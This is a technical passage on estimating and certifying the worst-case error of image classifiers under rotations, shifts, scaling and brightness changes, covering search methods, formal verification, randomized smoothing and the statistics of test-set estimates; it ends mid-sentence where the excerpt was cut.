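Grid and random searches ignore what earlier attempts reveal about where to look next. First-order search uses the slope of the loss. Starting from a random transformation, it repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_\Theta\big[\theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f(T_{\theta_t}(x)),\,y)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\Pi_\Theta$ brings any parameter that has left the range back to its edge.

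To calculate the slope, the software needs the rate at which each pixel's value changes with the angle or shift. Bilinear interpolation provides this rate. If a sideways shift places a new pixel a fraction $a$ of the way between old pixels with values 100 and 150, its value is $100 + 50a$, which rises by 50 per pixel of movement. This rate holds only until the new pixel reaches the next old one, after which its value is calculated from a different pair of neighbours. With rounding to the nearest pixel, the value would stay at 100 and then jump to 150, so the slope would be zero almost everywhere.

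If the matrix $J$ records how fast each pixel changes with each parameter, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = J^\top \nabla_{x'}\, \ell,$$

where $\nabla_{x'}\,\ell$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the transformed picture's pixels. That second factor comes from inside the network, so a tester who sees only the answers can't run this search as it stands. In return, the number of steps need not grow exponentially with the number of parameters. A single gradient calculation gives the slope for all of them at once.

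For pixel noise, such searches work very well. They are the obvious thing to try for rotations and shifts, too.

### The three searches on the same networks

Engstrom and colleagues ran all three searches on the same networks, in work first released in 2017 and revised in 2019. The searches covered the same range as the grid above, and the first-order search took 200 steps with a step size of 1% of the parameter range. The table gives the standard networks' accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful search.

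| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| First-order | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid, 775 points | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Trying ten random transformations per image lowered accuracy more than a 200-step gradient search did on all three datasets, and it took far less computation. On ImageNet, grid search lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while the gradient search lowered it by only 12.8.

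A weak search can also rank networks incorrectly. Under first-order search, an MNIST network trained on adversarial noise was slightly more accurate than the standard one (81% versus 80%), but under grid search it was far less accurate (1% versus 26%).

To find the cause, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the sideways shift for a few randomly chosen images. The surfaces had many local maxima with low loss. A gradient search stops at such a point because every small step lowers the loss, though a much higher loss may lie a few degrees away. MNIST had fewer of these maxima but large flat areas, where the slope barely indicates which way to move. Earlier work had found that gradient searches over pixel noise consistently reach points of high loss. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to the small number of parameters. One plausible explanation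 is that a search over thousands of pixels can usually find some direction that raises the loss, while a search over three parameters has few directions to try.

The angles that fool the classifier are scattered among safe ones, so two shortcuts also fail. Testing only the ends of the range, −30 and 30 degrees, can miss an image that the classifier gets wrong at 4 degrees. A tester can't find the smallest fooling angle by repeatedly halving an interval, because the classifier can be right at 15 degrees and wrong at 10.

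False peaks may not fully explain the gradient search's poor result. On CIFAR-10, a single random transformation left the standard network's accuracy at 60.93%, slightly below the 62.69% left by 200 gradient steps. A search that starts at a random point and only climbs should do at least as well as its starting point. The poor result may be partly due to this version of the method, because fixed-size steps can overshoot a narrow peak and leave the search lower than it began. Using many random starts and recording the worst point along each path would take more computation but could only find more failures.

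More recent evidence suggests that a better gradient method doesn't solve the problem. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, used APGD, a standard gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. They tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway, and counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. On 100 images, APGD did no better than random search when only the camera's roll angle could vary, and did worse when contrast could vary too. GeoRobust, a gradient-free search that Wang and colleagues built for classifiers, found the most failures at every limit on the roll angle. It divides the range into ever smaller boxes and concentrates on the promising ones.

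At close range, GeoRobust made the system fail on 90% of images with a roll of only about 15 degrees. At most distances, APGD had not reached that failure rate even at the experiment's limit of 45 degrees, so a tester who relied on it would have reported a far safer system.

This was not a classification test, and Theau and Ducoffe had to replace one component of the system with a version that allows gradients. On 1,000 images, the replacement's median error was close to the original's (6.8% against 5.9%), though some of its errors were much larger. Theau and Ducoffe attribute APGD's failure to the shape of the loss surface rather than the replacement.

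First-order search can still be useful for training, which requires hard examples but not necessarily the worst ones. Yang and colleagues confirmed that grid search finds the most fooling transformations, but they also found that five gradient steps produce training images more efficiently than worst-of-k.

### Searching for the nearest change of label

Manitest and ManiFool search for the smallest transformation that fools the classifier, so they must track how far each transformed image is from the original.

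Manitest, the method of Fawzi and Frossard, works outwards from "no change" over a grid of transformations, in order of distance:

1. Give "no change" a distance of zero and every other grid point a distance of infinity.
2. Among the points not yet settled, take the one with the smallest distance, settle it, and run the classifier on that version of the picture.
3. If the label differs from the original one, stop. The distance of this point is the image's score, after division by the overall size of its pixel values.
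4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring points and go back to step 2.

Manitest searches much as a route planner finds the shortest road between two towns, except that its paths can leave the grid lines. On a flat square grid with spacing 1, for example, it first finds that the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both at distance 1 from the start at $(0,0)$. Along the grid lines, $(1,1)$ is at distance 2. Manitest also considers paths that reach $(1,1)$ from between those two neighbours. It estimates the distance to their midpoint as 1, adds the remaining 0.71, and gets 1.71. The true distance is 1.41, and a finer grid brings the estimate closer. In the real method, the spacing depends on how much each small transformation changes the image.

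Manitest needs only the classifier's predicted labels. Its running time is proportional to $N \log N$ for $N$ visited points, but grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. Fawzi and Frossard consider this acceptable for affine transformations, which have at most six. They used steps of half a pixel for shifts, 0.1 for scale and $\pi/20$ radians (9 degrees) for rotation. With that rotation step, the search would miss a label change that occurs only between 3 and 6 degrees of pure rotation.

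The distances are also approximate. They are guaranteed to approach the true values as the grid gets finer only if a small step changes the image by the same amount in every direction, which is not generally true here. Fawzi and Frossard report that the estimates are accurate in practice when the steps are small enough.

ManiFool, by Kanbak and colleagues, avoids the grid by following gradients. Take a classifier with two labels, where $f(x)$ is positive for the current label and negative for the other. The gradient $\nabla f$ shows which pixel changes would alter $f$ fastest, but those changes generally look like noise, and no rotation or shift could produce them. ManiFool therefore finds the change of parameters whose effect on the picture comes closest to the desired one:

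$$u = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla f(x).$$

The first-order search above uses $J^\top$ times the gradient and leaves out the factor $(J^\top J)^{-1}$. That factor accounts for one degree of rotation and one pixel of shift changing a picture by different amounts. ManiFool chooses a step length that lowers $f$ as much as possible and adds part of the previous step, which Kanbak and colleagues found makes the search less likely to get stuck. It then transforms the picture and repeats until the label changes. The final transformation is all the steps chained together.

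With more than two labels, ManiFool runs once against each rival label and keeps the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label. On ImageNet, where each image has 999 rival labels, it tries only the highest-scoring ones to save time. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of rival labels tried and the maximum number of steps, and depends little on the number of transformation parameters. ManiFool needs access to the network's gradients.

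Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST images, using one small network and no graphics processor. They scored each method by the mean distance at which the label changed.

| Transformations allowed | Parameters | ManiFool score | ManiFool time per image | Manitest score | Manitest time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shift and rotation | 3 | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
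| Shift and scaling | 3 | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Shift, rotation and scaling | 4 | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's scores were between 1% and 9% higher than Manitest's. Both methods were run on the same network and images, so the higher scores don't mean that the network was more robust. ManiFool sometimes missed the nearest transformation that changes the label and stopped at a more distant one, which made its scores too high by at least that much on average. Manitest's scores may also be too high, because it finds the nearest such transformation only among its grid points.

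ManiFool was about nine times faster with four parameters, so Kanbak and colleagues used it alone for their ImageNet networks. If one of these networks scores higher than another, it may be more robust, or its gradients may be harder to follow. Engstrom and colleagues raise this objection, noting that nobody has shown how close ManiFool's results are to those of an exhaustive search. The MNIST comparison is reassuring for a small network on simple images, but it can't show how close the results are for large networks on photographs.

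### Why every search gives a lower bound

A search counts an image as a failure only after finding a transformation that causes a mistake. If $S_i$ is the set of transformations tried on image $i$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\theta \in S_i} e_i(\theta) \;\le\; E_{\text{worst}},$$

because the maximum over part of the range cannot exceed the maximum over all of it. Better searches raise the left-hand side, and none can push it above the true value. A tester can therefore pool results, counting an image as a failure if any search fools the classifier on it. The unmodified image belongs in every pool, since random draws and gradient steps may never return to it. For the minimal distance, the inequality runs the other way, and every search gives an upper bound.

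The bound also applies to a finite grid, unless the grid covers every distinct image that the range of transformations can produce. For example, an image that the classifier gets wrong only when it is rotated by between 4.3 and 5.7 degrees counts as safe on the 2-degree grid of Engstrom and colleagues.

The gaps between grid points sometimes make little difference. When Yang and colleagues replaced their 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points in some experiments, accuracy fell only slightly. In the ImageNet test by Wang and colleagues, a grid of shifts left accuracy at 59%, while GeoRobust reduced it to 57%, so the grid had missed transformations that cause misclassification for at least 2% of the images.

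A regular grid can be much worse at finding the worst transformation when its spacing matches a feature of the network's design. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests a small network designed so that whole-pixel shifts don't change its predictions, provided that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. On a 13 by 13 grid of whole-pixel shifts, up to 6 pixels each way, its worst-case accuracy was 68.4%, the same as its clean accuracy. On a grid of the same size with half-pixel steps, which reached only 3 pixels each way, worst-case accuracy fell to 62.9%.

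The network gives the same answer for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so even the second grid's 169 half-pixel shifts amount to only four different tests. These are no offset, half a pixel sideways, half a pixel vertically, and both together. The first grid contained only one of the four.

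## Can the worst case be computed exactly or bounded?

For a few transformations a tester can compute the worst case exactly. More often the best available answer is a pair of bounds. Any search gives the bound from below, and the bound from above comes from *certificates*. A certificate is a proof that no transformation in the range changes the classifier's answer on a given image. If $E_{\text{found}}$ is the error that the search found, and $C$ is the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified, then

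$$E_{\text{found}} \;\le\; E_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; 1 - C.$$

Suppose a search fools a classifier on 30 of 100 test images, and a proof method certifies 60 of the others. The worst-case error is then between 30% and 40%. The remaining ten images are undecided. For each one, either the search missed a damaging transformation, or none exists and the proof method was too weak to show that.

### Trying every distinct picture

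A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, but a stored picture is a finite grid of whole numbers, so many nearby angles can produce exactly the same picture. VeriVis, a tool Pei and colleagues built in 2017, therefore computes the *critical values*, the parameter values at which the transformed picture changes, and tests one picture for each.

For brightness, the critical values are the whole numbers. For contrast, if the software rounds down, a pixel with value 100 reaches 120 at a gain of 1.2 and stays there until the gain reaches 1.21. Every such change happens at a gain of $m/n$, where $n$ is the old pixel value and $m$ the new one, and both are at most 255. There are therefore at most 32,512 gains to test between 0.5 and 2. The true number is lower because some of these fractions are equal, such as 6/5 and 12/10.

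Rotation moves each pixel along a circle around the centre, and VeriVis rounds the pixel's new position to the nearest whole numbers. The rounded position changes only when the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. A pixel 100 places to the right of the centre has a height of $100\sin\theta$ after a rotation by $\theta$. It crosses 0.5 at 0.29 degrees, 1.5 at 0.86 degrees and 2.5 at 1.43 degrees, and the next crossing comes just after 2 degrees. The same happens in the other direction, so this pixel has six critical angles within 2 degrees either way. VeriVis sorts the critical angles of all pixels into one list, and the rotated image stays the same between any two neighbouring angles on it.

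The table gives the maximum number of critical values for a 224×224-pixel image and the average time VeriVis took to check one image on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, using a laptop with a GPU.

| Transformation | Range | Critical values (at most) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | 200 | 5 s |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels | 400 | 9 s |
| Contrast | gain 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 s |
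| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 715 s |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,799 s |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 1,864 s |

Like grid search, the method needs only the classifier's predictions. When it finishes, the lower and upper bounds are equal for that picture. Pei and colleagues compared each prediction with the one for the original picture, which gives the label-change rate. Comparing it with the true label instead gives the worst-case error with no extra computation. Across ten pictures, VGG-19's predicted label changed at an average of 25,308 of the rotation angles within 2 degrees.

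The ranges in the table are tiny, and computing time rises quickly beyond them. Rotation alone takes 715 seconds per original, or 83 days for 10,000 originals. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has up to 225,552 critical angles instead of 95,496. Combining transformations multiplies the counts. Pairing every rotation in the table with every contrast gain gives about 3.1 billion transformed pictures, or roughly nine months of computing, for a single original.

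A more basic limit is that enumeration depends on rounding. Most image software instead blends neighbouring pixels when it rotates a picture, and the blending weights change continuously with the angle. There are then no long ranges of angles over which the picture stays the same, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, judge enumeration infeasible. An exact result for rounded rotations also does not apply to blended ones, because the two procedures produce different pictures.

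### Covering the gaps with a slope

A tester who can't list every picture can still cover the gaps between tested ones by knowing how fast the classifier's answer can change. Take the margin $m(\theta)$, the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. If it never changes by more than $K$ per degree, then

$$m(\theta) \;\ge\; m(\theta_0) - K\,\lvert\theta - \theta_0\rvert.$$

A function with such a limit is *Lipschitz continuous*, and $K$ is its Lipschitz constant.

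Suppose the correct label leads by 0.15 on the unrotated picture and $K$ is 0.02 per degree. Within 5 degrees the lead can fall by at most 0.10, so it stays at 0.05 or more, and no rotation that small can change the label. Within 10 degrees it could fall by 0.20, to −0.05, so the test is undecided and the tester has to split the range. Three equal cells covering −10 to 10 degrees have their centres at about −6.7, 0 and 6.7 degrees. Each cell extends about 3.3 degrees either side of its centre, so the lead within it can fall by at most 0.067 from its value at the centre. If the lead is 0.12 at the left centre and 0.05 at the right, the left and middle cells are safe, but the right one is still undecided and the tester splits it again.

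GeoRobust, the box-splitting search by Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to rotation, shift and scaling together. It cuts boxes into thirds and prefers those that are large or have a low margin at the centre. Since it eventually splits every box, it can't overlook a region forever. After $T$ rounds with $n$ parameters, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

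with each parameter's range rescaled to length 1. Halving this gap takes about twice as many rounds with one parameter, but sixteen times as many with four.

Computing the smallest valid constant $K$ for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. GeoRobust instead uses the steepest slope it has found between tested points, and applies it to the box with the lowest margin so far. If the margin has a narrow dip between two tested points, the real slope is steeper and the bound may be wrong. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues call "verified" are therefore estimates rather than strict proofs. They seem to be good estimates when only one parameter varies. In each of five tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the verified accuracy equalled the accuracy on a grid of 2,000 points.

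The bounds are looser with four parameters. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested eighteen ImageNet networks on combinations of rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. The analysis took 3 to 11 seconds per picture. Six of the networks appear here, with the worst-case error implied by the two accuracy figures.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transformation found | "Verified" accuracy | Implied worst-case error |
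|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 34–42% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 46–52% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 46–69% |
| Large ViT | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 51–60% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 65–87% |
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 89–91% |

If the estimated bounds hold, Large BEiT was the most robust of the eighteen networks, because its upper bound on error is below the lower bound of every other network. The bounds don't show whether ResNet-50 or Large ViT is more robust, because ResNet-50's error could be anywhere from 46% to 69%, a range that contains all of Large ViT's. The search alone would rank ResNet-50 ahead.

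### Carrying bounds through the network

The slope of a whole network is hard to compute, but the slope of the transformation is not. The tester knows the formula for a rotation and can calculate a firm limit on how fast each pixel changes with the angle. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from that limit and follows its consequences through the network. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, set out the procedure, which for a short interval of angles runs as follows:

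1. Rotate the picture by several sampled angles. For each pixel, fit one straight line just below its sampled values and another just above them, as functions of the angle.
2. Calculate how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change.
3. Move the lines apart far enough to cover whatever could happen between the samples.
4. Carry the lines through the network, layer by layer, to get the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for each rival. If the first exceeds all the others, the whole interval is certified.

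For step 3, suppose the samples are 0.1 degrees apart and the gap changes by at most 5 levels per degree. No angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a sample, so the pixel can cross its line by at most 0.25 levels. Moving the line by that amount makes it valid everywhere in the interval.

Lines in the angle $\theta$ record how pixel values change together, which ranges alone do not. For example, if $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, and two pixels have the values $100 + 10\theta$ and $100 - 10\theta$, each value lies between 90 and 110. A method that keeps only these ranges concludes that the sum is between 180 and 220. Adding the lines instead cancels the $10\theta$ terms and gives exactly 200.

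The network itself adds slack to the bounds. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. If the bounds allow inputs from −1 to 3, the tightest straight upper bound on the output runs from 0 at the left end to 3 at the right. At an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. This slack builds up over the layers but is smaller when the inputs vary less, so splitting the range of transformations into shorter intervals is very effective. Cohen and colleagues certified an MNIST network against rotations of up to 30 degrees on 100 digits. They certified 86% of the digits with 6-degree intervals and 98% with 1-degree intervals. Clean accuracy, which is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, was also 98%, so the worst-case error on those digits is exactly 2%.

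DeepG reached the same 98% but took 211 seconds per digit. Super-DeepG, the version by Cohen and colleagues, took 0.40 seconds. It replaces DeepG's step-by-step optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because DeepG can run only on an ordinary processor.

Faster methods already existed, but their bounds were less precise. FGV bounds each arithmetic operation in the rotation separately, and Semantify-NN models the transformation inside the network. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that the latter approach often gives bounds too loose to be informative. Cohen and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained for FGV, and found that FGV certified at most 23% of images against rotations of up to 10 degrees, however finely they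 divided the range. Super-DeepG certified 65%, in about 2 seconds per image. The network's clean accuracy was 74%, so its worst-case error is known to lie between 26% and 35% even without searching for misclassified rotations.

The hardest pictures in these experiments, published in April 2026, came from TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller photographs and fewer classes. On a network with no special training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 pictures against rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per picture. DeepG could not handle a network of this size, and FGV certified 10% but ran out of memory with finer intervals.

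Precision also improves when the bounds follow each pixel's value more closely. PWL, a 2024 method by Batten and colleagues, bounds the value with several joined line segments instead of one straight line. On the MNIST network with 6-degree intervals, it certified 91%, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG, but took 28 seconds per digit instead of about one. Durand, Gariel and colleagues improved PWL and extended it to camera movements in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026). They passed the bounds to a *complete* verifier, which adds no slack inside the network and gives a definite answer if it has enough time. Some slack still remains because the verifier considers every picture that fits between the pixel bounds, including many that the moving camera could not produce.

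Durand and colleagues certified 61% of 100 MNIST digits and 69% of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures for a camera rolling 0 to 5 degrees about its line of sight, which rotates the picture. They certified no traffic signs for this or any of five other camera movements. The verifier ran out of time in 178 cases, so the traffic-sign result does not mean that the worst-case error is 100%.

Turning the camera sideways distorts the perspective, and the share of MNIST images that could be certified fell as the angle grew, from 76% at 1 degree to 57% at 3 degrees, 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues say that larger movements make the pixel values harder to approximate with lines, and that the usual remedy is to split the range. Cohen and colleagues certified far larger ranges on MNIST by splitting, though for plain rotation and a different network. The 0% at 10 degrees may therefore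 reflect loose bounds more than failures of the network. The same may be true of a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, which Durand and colleagues could certify on only 1% of pictures for rotations of 1 degree.

### Certifying a vote

Neither of these 2026 studies certifies a network on full-size ImageNet photographs. *Randomized smoothing* has reached that scale by certifying a new classifier built from the original network. This classifier randomly transforms the picture many times, runs the original network on each version, and returns the most common label.

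Brightness is the easiest case. Suppose the random brightness changes follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If someone has already brightened the picture by $b$ levels, the votes come from the same bell curve moved by $b$. The two curves overlap heavily when $b$ is small, so most of the votes must stay the same. Let the winning label get at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other label at most $p_B$. The winner then can't change as long as $b$ is smaller than

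$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma = 10$ levels, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this gives $r = 12.8$ levels. If the winner gets 99% of the votes and the others at most 1%, $r$ rises to 23.3 levels. The network's size and design do not appear in the formula, which is why the method can handle large networks.

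The argument depends on two successive changes being equivalent to a single combined change. For example, brightening by 5 levels and then by 10 is the same as brightening by 15, if no value hits the limits of 0 and 255. Rotations with blended pixels don't have this property, because rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice blends its pixels twice, and the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30 degrees. A proof has to allow for this *interpolation error*.

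Fischer and colleagues use two layers of voting. The outer vote is over random rotations. For each rotated picture, an inner vote over random pixel noise makes the answer robust to any pixel change up to size $E$, which they choose to exceed the interpolation error with high probability. This takes a lot of computing. For one MNIST digit, they used 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies of each. These two million runs of the network took about 22 seconds.

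The certificates also differ in what they cover. The strongest version proves that a picture someone may already have rotated gets the same label as the unseen original. A weaker version is enough for measuring error on a test set, because the tester has the originals and can estimate $E$ for each one. With the weaker version, Fischer and colleagues certified 90% of MNIST digits and 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures against rotations of up to 30 degrees. They reached 16% on ImageNet, but there they estimated the interpolation error from a sample of rotations instead of bounding it over all of them. They acknowledge that this restricts the guarantee to randomly chosen rotations, so the 16% does not give an upper bound on worst-case error.

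*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) closed that gap. Its method tests rotations spread over the range and has the classifier vote on copies of each rotated image with random pixel noise added. It uses the votes to calculate how large a pixel change each rotated image can withstand without changing the winning class. It then bounds the distance $M$ from any in-between rotation to the nearest tested one. If $M$ is always below the smallest tolerance $R$, no rotation in the range changes the winning class. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a 99% to 1% vote at every tested rotation, $R$ is about 1.16, so an in-between rotation within a Euclidean distance of 0.8 from a tested one is covered.

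To bound $M$, Li and colleagues compare many more rotations than they test by voting, and add a margin based on how fast pixel values can change. In one setting, they run the computationally intensive voting on only 556 rotations and compare 200 more in each gap between them. They also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so that corners left empty by rotation have no effect.

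They report certified accuracy alongside the accuracy that remained under random search and under stronger attacks, each measured on 500 test images. Together these figures give upper and lower bounds on the voting classifier's worst-case error.

| Pictures and range | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under random search | Accuracy under stronger attacks | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 70.6% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 23.6–29.4% |
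| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 30.8–36.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 62.2–69.6% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 37.4% | 36.4% | 63.6–73.6% |
| ImageNet, shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 30.8–50.0% |
| ImageNet, brightness up to 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 29.6–30.0% |

The bounds from the attacks and the proof differ by less than half a percentage point for brightness changes, which practically settles the question. They are 19 points apart for shifts, and these figures don't show whether the attacks were too weak or the proof too conservative.

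The upper ends of these ranges are not quite certain, because the tester estimates the vote shares from a finite number of runs. Li and colleagues allow each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so they should expect at most 0.5 false certificates on 500 pictures. Fischer and colleagues allow 1%, so they could expect up to ten on 1,000 pictures.

The certificates apply only to the voting classifier, which can be more or less robust than an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the voting classifier of Li and colleagues had 69.4% accuracy under the stronger attacks, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. On ImageNet with the same rotations, the two were almost equal, at 37.8% and 37.0%. With scaling of up to 30%, the ordinary ImageNet network did better, at 49.8% against 36.4%. Its true worst-case accuracy may be lower than 49.8%, however,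 because it has no certificate to limit how much the attacks missed.

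## How is vulnerability estimated across a test set, and which choices change the result?

A search or a certificate deals with one image at a time. To get a figure for the classifier, the tester combines the results for many images:

1. Fix the transformation range, the search method and the test images before seeing any results.
2. Run the search on each image, with the unmodified image as one of the candidates.
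3. Give the image a mark of 1 if the classifier mislabels any version of it, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the marks.
5. Attach an interval that shows how much the average could differ for another sample of images.

Take 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues. The search needs at most 1,000 × 775 = 775,000 predictions. Suppose 690 photographs fail, which is close to the rate they found for their standard network. The estimate $\hat E$ is then 69%, and its standard error is

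$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat E\,(1-\hat E)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{1000}} \approx 0.015.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 3 percentage points here, so it runs from 66% to 72%. With ten photographs, the same formula gives about 29 points either side, which is nearly useless, and the formula is also unreliable for so few images. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples. If seven out of ten images fail, it runs from 40% to 89%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many images.

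The formula does not work when no image fails, because it then gives an interval of zero width. After 1,000 images without a failure, the true error could still be as high as 0.3%. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. A thousand frames from 100 video clips contain many near-copies, and may provide little more information than 100 separate photographs.

The *bootstrap* is an alternative that needs no formula. The tester repeatedly draws images from the test set, allowing repeats, and measures how much the result varies between draws. Hu and colleagues used it to check whether random image changes lowered a network's accuracy at recognising cars. With added noise, a ResNet-50 network lost an estimated 0.45 points of accuracy, with an upper 95% limit of about 1.5 points. The network did not pass because they required evidence of no loss, although the data don't rule out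 a loss of zero. For worst-case error, a tester can resample the marks from step 3 without repeating any searches. If the images come from video clips, the tester should resample whole clips.

### More images or a better search

The interval covers only one of the two ways in which the estimate can be wrong. Let $E_{\text{search}}$ be the error that the chosen search would find, on average, with an unlimited supply of similar images, and let $E_{\text{worst}}$ be the true worst-case error on that supply. Then

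$$\hat E - E_{\text{worst}} = \underbrace{(\hat E - E_{\text{search}})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{search}} - E_{\text{worst}})}_{\text{search shortfall}}.$$

Sampling error can raise or lower the estimated vulnerability, and it shrinks as the number of test images grows. An incomplete search for the worst-case transformation can only lower the estimate, because it can only miss failures, and adding images does not reduce this error.

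On the same ImageNet network, Engstrom and colleagues found an error of 37% with a gradient search and 69% with a grid search. If measured on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, an error of 37% would have a confidence interval of only ±0.4 percentage points. That interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for the more than 30 points that the gradient search missed.

A tester who can run only a fixed number of predictions therefore has to choose between testing more images and trying more transformations on each one. The 775,000 predictions above could instead cover ten random transformations on each of 77,500 images. This would shrink the interval from about 3 points to 0.4, but the error found would be around 52% instead of 69%. The smaller sample with the full grid is much better for a claim about the worst case.

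Because testing can only undercount failures on the sampled images, the safest claim is a lower bound. If 690 of 1,000 images fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the worst-case error is at least 66%. An upper bound requires certificates, and these are also subject to sampling error. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, Li and colleagues placed the error of their voting classifier between 62.2% and 69.6% on 500 images. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to roughly 58% to 74% for ImageNet images in general.

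### Which images to count

Worst-case error is the number of failures divided by the number of test images. Some testers exclude images that the classifier mislabels even when untransformed, and report failures as a share of the rest. The two figures can give very different impressions, as they do in the grid results for two of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet networks.

| Training | Clean error | Worst-case error | Added error | Failures among images first labelled correctly |
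|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0% | 68.6% | 44.5% | 58.6% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 34.0% | 67.1% | 33.1% | 50.1% |

The second network leads by 1.5 points on worst-case error and by 8.5 points in the last column. Most of the extra lead arises because the second network mislabels more images before they are modified, and the last column excludes those images.

The last column is a reasonable measure of how often some transformation can make a classifier mislabel a picture it otherwise gets right, but each network is tested on a different set of pictures. Restricting both networks to the pictures that both label correctly makes the comparison fair, but that set is easier. The interval also widens, because only about 760 of the 1,000 test images remain for the standard network.

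Selecting images in advance has a similar effect. Shifman and Weiss drew 1,000 ImageNet images from those in which the labelled object stays inside the frame under every shift they planned to test, so that a network wouldn't be marked wrong for missing an object that had left the frame. The results therefore apply to such images, and the error might be higher for images with objects near the edge.

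### Comparing two classifiers

If classifier A has a worst-case error of 69% and classifier B has 66%, each measured on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. B's lower error could therefore easily be due to chance.

Testing both on the same images is much more precise, because some images are hard for every classifier and those no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose 640 images fool both classifiers, 290 fool neither, 50 fool only A and 20 fool only B. The totals are again 690 and 660. Only the 70 images on which the classifiers differ matter for the comparison. With $b = 50$ and $c = 20$, the standard error of the difference is

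$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{70 - 0.9}}{1000} \approx 0.008.$$

The interval is now 3 points plus or minus 1.6, so B's lead is clear. But pairing doesn't remove search shortfall. If a gradient search works better on A than on B, B will appear more robust no matter how many images they share.

These intervals describe particular trained networks. A claim about a design or a training method also needs several training runs, because repeating the same training gives a slightly different network each time. Volpi and Murino averaged results over three runs of a CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy was 94.6%, with almost no variation between runs. They also used an evolutionary search to look for the sequence of colour, brightness and contrast changes that lowered accuracy most. Under the worst sequence found, accuracy averaged 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 15 points.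 Sampling error on the 10,000 test images would be about 1 point. The spread, which a single run would not have shown, combines differences between the networks with randomness in the search.

### Choosing one transformation for the whole set

The set-level worst case needs an extra precaution. Here the tester estimates the error of every candidate transformation and reports the highest. Some candidates score badly on this particular sample by chance, and picking the maximum favours them:

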